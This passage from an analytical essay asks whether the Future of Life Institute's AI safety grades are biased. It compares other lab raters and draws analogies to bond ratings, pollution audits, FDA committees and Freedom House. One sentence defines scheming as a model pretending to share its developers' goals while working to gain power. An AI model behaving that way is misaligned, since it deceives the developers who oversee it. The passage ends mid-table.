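These claims are about why people lobby, and they could all be correct even if every grade is right. If Anthropic does support safety laws because they burden its competitors, the direct effect on the index would be in the policy engagement indicator, where panelists might be rewarding self-interest as if it were public spirit. With equal weights, moving Anthropic from an A to an F on that indicator would lower its overall score by about 0.07 points, far less than its lead over OpenAI. Sacks would need evidence about Anthropic's tests, its policies or the panel to cast doubt on the rest of its grade.

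Andreessen's argument applies more directly to the grades because some panelists study AI risk for a living. But most of them are professors who could work on other parts of computer science, and they grade without pay. The argument also applies to the people who make it. Andreessen's firm led a large investment in Mistral in December 2023 and joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws. The fund started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, over twice FLI's income for that year.

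FLI makes it easier for critics to treat its grades and its lobbying as one thing. In the release that announced the winter grades, Cumming quoted Tegmark's complaint that US companies "continue lobbying against binding safety standards". Tegmark also told Kulp that he wanted AI to have something like the FDA, the US agency that approves new drugs. Nong, who assembled the evidence for the panel, told Krishan that corporate self-governance is "just in itself inadequate". She said this after the grading and may have concluded it from the evidence. Even so, her remark would help a critic more than anything the companies have said, because it shows that a person who prepared the grading sheets shares FLI's position on regulation.

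### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI has gone further than any other graded company by challenging the safety groups' funding in court. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, and OpenAI countersued in April 2025. As a party to the lawsuit, OpenAI could subpoena documents from outsiders, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that it had sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The recipients included FLI; Encode, whose president, Sneha Revanur, sits on the grading panel; and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has also graded AI companies on whether they kept their safety commitments.

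OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. According to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, it asked about the group's funders and any communication with Musk. It also demanded Calvin's private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees while Encode was supporting SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI demanded details of his group's funding and of its conversations with journalists and officials about OpenAI's restructuring.

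Both men denied that Musk funded their organizations, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that questions about Encode's funding were legitimate because it had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case without fully disclosing that funding. Some of OpenAI's staff were uneasy, and Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode didn't look good.

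No court ruling supports either side's account of Encode's motives. Encode objected to the demand for private messages and sent none. Calvin said OpenAI never replied to the objection, which left a judge nothing to decide. He also said a magistrate judge had criticized OpenAI's demands for evidence in the Musk case more generally, but that criticism concerns OpenAI's conduct in the lawsuit, not who pays for an index.

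Kwon's reason for asking was fair in Encode's case, since a judge reading a brief may want to know whether one of the parties paid for it. But that reason doesn't explain why OpenAI would need Encode's messages to legislators about a state bill. OpenAI had a different reason to ask FLI about Musk, who did give FLI money in its early years. In 2025, FLI's accounts show that nearly all its income came from the Lightcone Foundation, so Musk can't have been an important source of funds that year unless his money came through Lightcone.

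The subpoenas also gave FLI and Revanur a reason to resent OpenAI, but the later grades show no sign of resentment. OpenAI's overall grade rose from a C in Summer 2025 to a C+ that winter, after the subpoenas became public. The grade fell back to a C in 2026, a change too small to mean much. OpenAI answered FLI's survey in both later editions.

### When a motive matters

FLI's reasons for wanting a finding to be true don't make it false. The wealth of its donors and the opinions of its staff are irrelevant to findings that anyone can check, such as whether Mistral has published a safety framework or whether xAI is missing from the list of companies that returned the survey. If FLI had reported either one falsely, the company could refute it with a link.

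A letter grade is harder to check, and FLI keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore have to trust the panel to some extent, so it is reasonable for them to ask what the panelists and their hosts want. Those motives can be a reason to give the grades less weight even without proof of dishonesty, as with a witness's testimony.

How much less weight the grades deserve should depend on whether the panel would have graded differently if the companies had behaved differently. In Information Sharing, the nine companies' grades range from B+ to D-, so the panelists were clearly responding to differences between them. In Existential Safety, the grades range only from D+ to F, and six companies got an F. All six may deserve it, but a panel that had decided in advance that no company was prepared for superintelligence would have given similar grades, so there is more reason to suspect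 that the panelists' views affected the grades in that category.

The companies' motives matter too, because the panel also relies on what they say about themselves, which FLI can't verify. A lab could raise its grade by exaggerating its safety work in a technical report or survey answer, and the labs have far more money at stake in the grades than FLI does.

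## Do raters with other funders and other aims rank the labs differently?

If FLI's opinions or donors determined how its index ranks the labs, raters with other opinions and donors should rank the labs differently. Three other raters have scored enough of the same labs for a comparison. SaferAI scores what labs promise in their safety frameworks, a Stanford group scores how much they disclose, and the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored what they do to prevent extreme risks. All three rank Anthropic above the other labs that FLI grades, but they disagree about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

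### Three other ways to score a lab

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates companies only on their safety frameworks, the documents in which labs describe how they will identify and control severe risks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the ratings SaferAI released in July 2025. SaferAI scored each of 65 criteria from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, if the practice is exemplary. In December 2025, its researchers presented scores for twelve companies.

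The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. Two researchers divided up the first round of scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, followed by G42, an Emirati company, with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Anthropic's narrow lead depends on governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Across the other three groups, OpenAI averaged 33% and Anthropic 29%.

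SaferAI has its own conflict of interest. As it discloses in footnotes, it helped G42 write the framework that came third. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would probably do well on SaferAI's criteria even if the scorers were scrupulous. FLI doesn't grade G42, so the score doesn't affect a comparison of the two raters.

Stein-Perlman worked alone on AI Lab Watch (2025), which he launched without funding and last updated in September 2025. His aims are close to FLI's, since he says he worries that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. He scored the labs in seven categories and gave the most weight to risk assessment (27%) and preventing scheming (21%), in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while working to gain power. On July 13, 2025, his overall scores were 27% for Anthropic, 21% for Google DeepMind, 17% for OpenAI and 5% for Meta. He calls the weights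 and scores "largely judgment calls", and he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers".

His views on future AI lowered the scores more than they affected the order. Three of his categories make little sense to someone who doubts that AI will soon become very powerful: scheming, security against the most capable state hackers, and planning for dangerous capabilities to appear soon. Without them, Anthropic's score rises from 27% to 42%, and the top four companies stay in the same order, though Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI shrinks to less than one point.

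The Stanford group is the furthest of the three from the AI-risk community. It is part of the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and has scored AI developers on 100 transparency indicators since 2023 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Many of the disclosures it looks for have little to do with catastrophic risk. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports, for example, that ten of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed no key information about their environmental impact.

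*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) describes how the group designs indicators, chooses companies, gathers and scores information, and then asks the companies to clarify their practices. The group contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted reports on their own flagship models, and Stanford's team wrote the reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

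AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops* reports that IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, ahead of Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. FLI grades none of these three. Anthropic came fourth with 46, although it had not submitted a report. Google (41), OpenAI (35) and Meta (31) had submitted reports and scored lower.

A digital-rights or consumer group would provide a better test than Stanford, because its staff would be less likely to know the people who work on AI risk or to depend on the same funders.

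### How closely the rankings agree

The table compares the three raters with FLI's winter edition, which came out in the same month as two of the other sets of scores. Each company is ranked only against the others in the table. Z.ai is missing because only FLI scored it, and AIgazine's list of the Stanford scores leaves out xAI.

| Company | FLI, Dec 2025 | SaferAI, Dec 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stanford, Dec 2025 |
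|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.67) | 1st (34%) | 1st (27%) | 1st (46) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd (17%) | 3rd (35) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (2.08) | 4th (20%) | 2nd (21%) | 2nd (41) |
| xAI | 4th (1.17) | 5th (16%) | 5th (3%) | Not listed |
| Meta | 5th (1.10) | 3rd (21%) | 4th (5%) | 5th (31) |
| DeepSeek | 6th (1.02) | Not scored | 6th (1%) | 4th (32) |
| Alibaba | 7th (0.98) | Not scored | Not scored | 6th (26) |

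Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. If $d_i$ is the difference between company $i$'s two ranks and the raters share $n$ companies, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

FLI and Stein-Perlman, for instance, have six rated companies in common. Their rankings differ by one place each for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/210$, or 0.89. The next table gives $\rho$ for every pair of raters, based on rankings of the companies they both rate. Some pairs also have Amazon or Microsoft in common, which FLI doesn't grade.

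| Raters | Companies shared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 0.89 |
| FLI and Stanford | 6 | 0.89 |
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 |
| AI Lab Watch and Stanford | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Lab Watch and SaferAI | 6 | 0.81 |
| SaferAI and Stanford | 5 | 0.20 |

FLI's ranking does not stand out from the others, which is evidence that FLI's views did not badly distort it. FLI agrees with Stanford, whose aims differ most from its own, as closely as it agrees with Stein-Perlman, who shares its main concern. The largest disagreement is between SaferAI and Stanford.

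These correlations are fragile because the raters share so few companies. If xAI came last at Stanford, including it would raise the correlation between SaferAI and Stanford from 0.20 to 0.54 and lower that between FLI and Stanford from 0.89 to 0.71. Comparing SaferAI's scores with FLI's Summer 2026 edition instead of the winter one raises their correlation from 0.70 to 0.90, only because Meta overtook xAI in FLI's ranking.

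Most of the agreement behind the correlation of 0.89 comes from separating Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do more on safety, from the other three companies. Anyone who follows the industry could have made that division without grading anything. A rater who put those three labs first and ordered the companies within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.77 with FLI. Chance alone is still an unlikely explanation for the 0.89, because only 12 of the 720 possible orders of six companies would match FLI's that closely.

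### Transparency, promises and conduct

The raters disagree partly because they measure different things. Stein-Perlman and Stanford both rank Google DeepMind second among the labs, but SaferAI ranks it fourth of five. Stein-Perlman gave it credit for its safety research, which SaferAI does not consider. SaferAI found that much of Google DeepMind's framework leaves the company free to change its mind.

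Meta does best with SaferAI, which praised it for describing specific ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. But SaferAI checks only whether a framework includes a practice, and acknowledges that it can't tell whether the practice is well designed or whether the company follows it. It gives the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results but then released Grok 4 without a model card. FLI's panel also considers conduct. In the summer edition, the panel marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. SaferAI would not count that enforcement because it isn't in the framework.

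SaferAI's ratings show how much the choice of evidence can matter. For its first ratings, in October 2024, it read all the public documents it could assess, including research papers and reports on individual models. It then restricted itself to frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and might gain an unfair advantage. Google DeepMind ranked second in the first round but fell behind OpenAI in the next. SaferAI was as concerned about AI risk as before, but the frameworks had changed, so the new method may not fully explain the change in ranking.

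One disagreement points to a criterion specific to FLI, credit for returning its survey. In the winter edition, FLI ranked xAI above Meta, while SaferAI and Stein-Perlman both ranked Meta higher. xAI led by only 0.07 points, about the value of full credit for the survey, which xAI had returned and Meta had not. In the summer edition, after Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped, FLI also ranked Meta above xAI. Meta's fuller framework may also have contributed to the change.

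Stanford also tends to give higher scores to companies that cooperate. The seven that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points, and the five others on AIgazine's list averaged 27. Mistral, which didn't submit one, scored 18, below Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral has complained that FLI penalizes open developers, but Stanford was scoring disclosure and still put Mistral below every other FLI-graded company on that list. DeepSeek and Meta also scored poorly, and Stanford HAI concluded that releasing a model openly doesn't guarantee transparency about it.

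### Do other raters give such low scores?

Agreement about the order is little evidence of whether FLI is too harsh, since prior views could lower every company's grade equally. The raters' scales also aren't comparable, so although neither SaferAI nor Stein-Perlman gave any lab more than 35% in 2025, they aren't necessarily harsher than FLI. SaferAI chose criteria that describe an ideal, and calculated that a company combining the best practices of all twelve companies would still score only 54%. FLI's panel used SaferAI's indicators in Summer 2026 but gave Anthropic a B- for its framework.

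Raters who took their standards from governments gave much higher scores. At the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, fifteen researchers in fields including AI safety and governance checked companies against 42 policies the UK government had recommended for frontier AI. The best company met 82% of them. Another group of researchers scored sixteen companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, and the scores ranged from 17% to 83%, according to Longterm Wiki. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%.

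A company can meet commitments it helped shape more easily than an ideal taken from the nuclear industry, so the higher scores don't prove that FLI is too strict. They do show that people who work on AI safety will give a lab a high score if someone else writes the criteria. FLI's finding that no company earned more than a C+ therefore depends heavily on the standard FLI chose, even if every panelist applied it fairly.

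### How independent is the agreement?

All three of the other raters supply something that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses. According to FLI, SaferAI provided the indicators for the Safety Frameworks domain and underlying evidence for it. FLI took much of its record of the labs' safety research from Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, and added later papers and companies he had not covered. Stanford's CRFM runs two of the benchmarks in the Current Harms domain.

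Raters can agree because they share sources, as they do on safety research. Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic 68%, Google DeepMind 56% and OpenAI 37% for supporting safety research. FLI's publication counts put the three labs in the same order, but this isn't a separate finding because FLI built its list on his. SaferAI also cites him for its statement that Grok 4 exceeded danger thresholds in a draft of xAI's framework.

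Even if the four raters did not borrow from each other, they would read many of the same documents. The labs wrote most of these, so one exaggerated claim could mislead all four raters. Only an auditor with access to the lab could discover the exaggeration.

The raters also know some of the same people. SaferAI presented its first rating system in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Stein-Perlman announced his scorecard there too. Brundage (2026) and co-authors from SaferAI, Stanford, Mila and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote a paper on auditing AI companies. Three of FLI's panelists work at Mila or the Oxford initiative. This is weak evidence of a common outlook, since Stanford is a large university and the co-authors didn't have to endorse every claim in the paper. Little is known about whether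 the raters share funders.

Agreement among these raters is therefore weak evidence about whether bias affected FLI's ranking, because shared mistakes or copied evidence could produce that agreement as easily as sound judgment. Stanford's ranking counts for more than the other two because Stanford has different aims, but it measures only disclosure. It makes it harder to argue that only raters who share FLI's fears could put Anthropic first, but it provides much less evidence about whether Anthropic's safety measures work.

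### A comparison that could reveal bias

A better test would have two panels of experts grade the nine companies from the same FLI sheets, on FLI's scale. One panel would be experts who think an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, and the other would be experts who think the danger is exaggerated. Neither panel would see the other's grades.

FLI's Safety Frameworks domain offers a partial test, because the panel graded SaferAI's indicators separately from SaferAI. In Summer 2026 the panel ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI's earlier ranking was the same except that Meta was just ahead of Google DeepMind. But the panel graded newer versions of several frameworks, and both groups take catastrophic risk seriously, so the comparison can't show how a skeptic would have ranked the labs.

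With two opposed panels, the difference between their average grades for company $c$ would have two parts:

$$\bar g_{c}^{\text{skeptical}}-\bar g_{c}^{\text{concerned}}=\delta+\gamma_c$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference across all nine companies, and $\gamma_c$ is how far the difference for company $c$ departs from that average. If the skeptics graded every company half a letter higher, $\delta$ would be 0.5 and every $\gamma_c$ would be zero. The panelists' views would then affect how bad the industry looks but not how the labs rank. If the skeptics raised Mistral by a full letter and Anthropic by nothing, the panelists' views would also affect the ranking.

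Some differences would arise by chance. If panelists' errors are unrelated and typically about half a letter grade, the gap between two panels of seven would vary by about $0.5\sqrt{2/7}$, or 0.27 points, for each company in each domain. A third panel with the same views as the concerned panel would show how much two like-minded groups differ in practice. The skeptics' grades would be evidence of an effect of prior views only if they differed from the concerned panel's by more than the two like-minded panels' grades did.

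The results would be most useful if broken down by domain. A large gap between the panels' grades in Existential Safety would be expected, because the panels would disagree about whether the danger is real. If the skeptics also failed Mistral on whistleblowing and safety frameworks, it would be hard to attribute its low grades there to FLI's opinions. If they gave it a C instead, Mistral would have better evidence for its complaint than it has now.

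Using the same sheets would leave one possible source of bias untested, since FLI's staff chose the indicators and evidence. In a second round, each side could write its own criteria and collect its own evidence, and both panels could grade both sets. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes criteria that governments, academics and civil society groups could use to judge the labs' frameworks, and these could serve as a further check. Skeptics might want to revise them first, because they come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where FLI panelist Robert Trager works. Skeptics could run the first round without FLI's permission, because FLI publishes its grading sheets.

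## What happens to ratings in other fields when the payer or the rater's views change?

Comparing AI safety raters can't show which of them is right, because nobody has an independent measure of how safe the labs are. Ratings in some other fields are easier to check. When credit rating agencies changed who paid them, researchers could compare the ratings before and after, and later see which borrowers defaulted. Pollution inspectors can check a reading by measuring a factory's smoke again.

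These fields also help to separate distortion from mere disagreement. Two raters can score the same company differently because they define quality differently, read different documents or make honest mistakes. Their disagreement becomes evidence of distortion when it follows something that shouldn't matter, such as who pays. Suppose $g_c$ is one rater's score for company $c$, $m_c$ is another rater's score for the same company, and $s_c$ is the first rater's stake in it. Then

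$$g_c-m_c=\alpha+\beta s_c+u_c$$

Here $\alpha$ is how much more lenient the first rater is in general, $\beta$ is the extra leniency that comes with a larger stake, and $u_c$ is disagreement unrelated to the stake. Raters who use different criteria can disagree a great deal even when $\beta$ is zero. A positive $\beta$ may not reflect bias if the stake also gives the rater better information, and researchers have debated whether this happens with bond ratings.

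### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so between the two changes only Moody's took money from the companies it rated.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, Moody's ratings were higher. Afterward, S&P's ratings rose to match them. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at the time. In the version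 published a year later, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) reported that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, or lower credit quality, where the issuer needed more help.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same change and defended the higher ratings. A company that pays an agency may share information with it that the public doesn't have. Bonsall found that more optimistic ratings from agencies paid by issuers predicted greater profits later, and that these agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults. If he is right, S&P's earlier ratings were too harsh, and the new ones were higher because S&P knew more.

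Labs that answer FLI's survey get better grades, which raises a similar question, since panelists may be rewarding cooperation or learning something real from the answers. Default records eventually help to settle such questions about bonds, but the labs have no comparable record.

More recent evidence makes it harder to defend the agencies. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. For example, under a 2005 credit agreement, Disney would have paid the same rate if S&P had lowered its rating from A+ to A, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 more a year. The amount a client loses from a downgrade therefore varies from step to step, partly because of how the lender wrote the contract.

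When a downgrade would cost the client one standard deviation more, credit rating agencies were 0.67 percentage points less likely to issue it in a given quarter, a 26% reduction from a rate of roughly 2.6%. The pattern held when Herpfer and Maturana compared different periods within the same loan, and after a collapse in commodity prices that hurt some borrowers so visibly that they had little chance of hiding it. The agencies were most reluctant to downgrade when their own rating decided the interest rate and the client was potentially more profitable to them.

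Bonsall's defense fits these results poorly. Borrowers facing costly downgrades did not go on to do better than others, and by a standard measure they were closer to default than other borrowers with the same rating. Their ratings appear to have been too high, which is evidence of distortion rather than just a difference of opinion. Bonsall's study covers the 1970s and the newer study covers 2001 to 2016, so both could be right about their own period.

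S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana did not find that the pattern weakened afterward. They also found that the banks that made the loans charged higher rates where the conflict was greater, while the investors who later bought the loans demanded much less compensation for it. Most people who see an AI company's grade in a news story are probably more like the later investors, since they don't know enough about the rater to adjust for its interests.

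Having someone other than the rated company pay doesn't guarantee better ratings. In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was less strict than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower. Ratings evidently depend on an agency's methods as well as on who pays it.

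### When the payer or owner has a stake

Egan-Jones also shows that a rater can have a conflict of interest even if it takes no money from the companies it rates. In January 2013 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sanctioned it for false statements in its registration documents. Egan-Jones had claimed not to know whether its subscribers held long positions, which gain when a company does well, or short positions, which gain when it does badly, but its staff knew this about some clients. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), staff told the founder, who was also the main analyst, about a client's position at least three times.

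Nobody showed that knowing clients' positions changed a rating at Egan-Jones, but three accounting professors, Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, tested whether it could. Graduate business students acted as rating analysts, using the output of a credit rating model for two companies. Some were told that an important client held a long position in the companies, and others that the client held a short one. Those told of a long position gave higher ratings. The gap was smaller when the companies' other investors were sophisticated enough to notice an inaccurate rating.

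The two positions resemble those of a donor with shares in a lab and a donor with a grudge against one. The experiment makes pressure from either kind of donor more plausible, but its student participants had no professional reputation to protect, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among experienced graders. Its result about sophisticated investors would favor AI indexes if knowledgeable readers checked the grades, but few people read FLI's grading sheets.

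Ownership can have a similar effect even when no client asks for a rating. After Moody's went public in 2000, two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it for a decade. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which these two shareholders had important investments more favorably than S&P did. The difference grew with the size and duration of the shareholders' investment. Neither the companies' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explained it.

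The Moody's case is the closest parallel to Jaan Tallinn's position. He sits on FLI's board and led an early investment in Anthropic. Moody's analysts presumably knew who the large shareholders were, as FLI's staff know about Tallinn, and nobody had to give them instructions. But Moody's employees assigned its ratings, whereas outside panelists assign FLI's grades. FLI also has no shareholders to please or profits to distribute.

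The parallel with bond ratings is a reason to take the tie seriously, but a bias of the size seen there would not explain Anthropic's position. If one rating category equals a full letter grade, a bias as large as the increase at S&P would add about 0.2 points. Without it, Anthropic's Summer 2026 score would have been 2.46, still a C+ and 0.18 points ahead of OpenAI. The two scales aren't really comparable, so this is only a rough comparison of size.

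### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence that changing the payer can change what a rater reports comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The regulator could already disbar dishonest auditors, and no auditing firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

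Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the experiment for two years with 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover a proper audit.
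- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

The engineering colleges also repeated readings at some factories that still paid their own auditors. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. The auditors were apparently choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

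Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up. Some false reporting continued, and auditors in the reformed group still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges did.

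Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully about the factories in the reformed group, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from taking control of payment away from the factories. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't measure the effect of each. They argue that the changes depended on one another, because a factory could otherwise have undermined the fixed fee with a bribe. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation relative to factories under the old system. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, though the researchers had not randomized its timing.

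The labs neither choose nor pay FLI's graders, a safeguard that Gujarat's old system most obviously lacked. But FLI has no equivalent of the repeat reading, since nobody goes into a lab to check whether a safety test happened as described. Independent funding removes a reason for graders to report falsely, but it doesn't help them detect a company's false claims.

Factories in Gujarat that paid their own auditors spent about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually have cost, and Duflo and colleagues inferred that auditors often skipped measurements. FLI's panelists are unpaid and have no client to please, but volunteers with limited time will probably depend more on the evidence FLI's staff give them.

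### Drug trials and the people who judge them

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Lundh and colleagues reviewed the effect of this funding for the Cochrane Collaboration. Their systematic review covered 48 papers that compared studies by sponsor, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a drug or device worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that the treatment was beneficial.

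*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives a newer comparison, among trials that all had some industry money. Results favored the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials that industry funded alone (92%), and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). The ratio of the odds is

$$\frac{279/24}{85/21}\approx 2.9$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.4. An odds ratio of 2.9 can sound as if favorable results were nearly three times as common, but the difference is 12 percentage points.

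Part of that difference may not reflect bias, because a company might fund a trial by itself when it is most confident in the drug. A sponsor can also get a favorable result without anyone falsifying data, by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or measuring outcomes on which the drug is likely to do well. FLI, like a sponsor, chooses the questions, so its panelists could answer honestly and still produce results that suit its policy aims.

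The outside experts who vote on new drugs are a closer comparison to panelists. They sit on committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs, and some have received money from drug companies. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined whether those who had received money voted in favor of the companies that paid them. Her data covered 1,379 committee members and, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016), almost 16,000 votes over 15 years.

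Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote in its favor. Members with ties to several companies showed no such bias. One likely reason is that an expert who works for several competitors doesn't depend on any one of them and may even gain if the drug fails. Companies may also hire experts who already like their drugs, in which case the tie reflects the opinion instead of causing it. The same uncertainty applies to FLI's grants to organizations that its panelists run, since FLI presumably funds people who already share its concerns.

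If exclusive ties are the main problem, a panelist who advises several labs might be less worrying than one who advises a single lab. Stuart Russell's work for Elon Musk's lawyers is closer to an exclusive tie, because Musk owns one graded company and was suing another.

A bias in individual votes need not change a committee's decision. The advocacy group Public Citizen studied 221 FDA committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, the study found only a weak relationship between members' conflicts of interest and their votes, and excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. Public Citizen still recommended that members with large conflicts stand aside. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that also found little practical effect on outcomes.

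This is less reassuring for an index that averages grades. If one member of an eleven-person committee changes sides, an 8–3 vote becomes 7–4 and the result stays the same. But one biased panelist always moves an average, and a small movement can change a letter grade.

Money can also reach panelists through their organizations. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines how often drug companies fund the advocacy groups in which the FDA committee members who represent patients and consumers are active. The FDA has given these ties less attention than its scientists' finances. The prevalence of such ties doesn't show whether they change votes. FLI's grants to Encode and to Russell's association are a similar kind of tie, except that the money comes from the rater and not from a rated company.

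### Freedom House and the friends of the United States

A rater's funding is easier to trace than its opinions. In a chapter on the FDA's committees, the National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* discussed "intellectual bias" separately from financial conflicts, and covered financial conflicts more than any other subject. Freedom House, a US organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, is probably the best example of how a rater's political outlook might affect its ratings. It also campaigns for democracy and has long received much of its money from the US government. Critics have accused it of giving better scores to US allies.

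*Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices* (Steiner, 2016) tested the accusation by using other democracy indexes as benchmarks. It examined whether the differences between Freedom House's scores and theirs vary with measures of a country's relations with the United States, such as how similar the two countries' alliances are. Those relations are the stake, $s_c$, in the equation above.

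Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that, during the Cold War, Freedom House gave countries close to the United States better scores than the other indexes would predict. The results for the later period, with data mostly from 1989 to 2000, were less consistent but still suggested some bias. *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), an earlier version of the article, described the later bias as smaller. Both results provide little evidence about the scores Freedom House publishes today.

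Freedom House might appear to favor US allies without being biased, if it measures democracy more accurately than the other indexes do and the United States gets along better with countries that really are more democratic. Steiner thought this explanation very unlikely, because the pattern appeared against several benchmarks and with several measures of US relations.

Indexes can also disagree without being biased. In Steiner's data, they differed widely on Panama in 1989, apparently because they had assessed it at different points in a year of rapid political change. Steiner left Panama out of some of his models. A critic who looked only at Panama might have mistaken the gap for political bias, and someone could make the same mistake today with two AI indexes that have different cutoff dates.

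The Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* argues that Freedom House's reports on five democracies disadvantage conservative parties by treating disputed policy questions, such as immigration and abortion, as matters of human rights. This resembles the complaint that FLI's criteria give credit for supporting its policies. The Hudson Institute, a think tank with conservative sympathies, quotes the reports as evidence. The quotations may show that Freedom House takes sides on those questions, but without a benchmark they can't show that its scores are wrong.

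A crude version of Steiner's method can be applied to the AI indexes. Anthropic is the closest FLI has to an ally, because it supported California's SB 53 and one of its shareholders sits on FLI's board. If either fact influenced the panel, Anthropic's lead over its main competitors should be larger in FLI's index than in others. The table compares Anthropic's 2025 scores with the average for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

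| Rater | Anthropic | Average of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, winter edition | 2.67 | 2.20 | 22% |
| SaferAI | 34% | 26.5% | 28% |
| AI Lab Watch | 27% | 19% | 42% |
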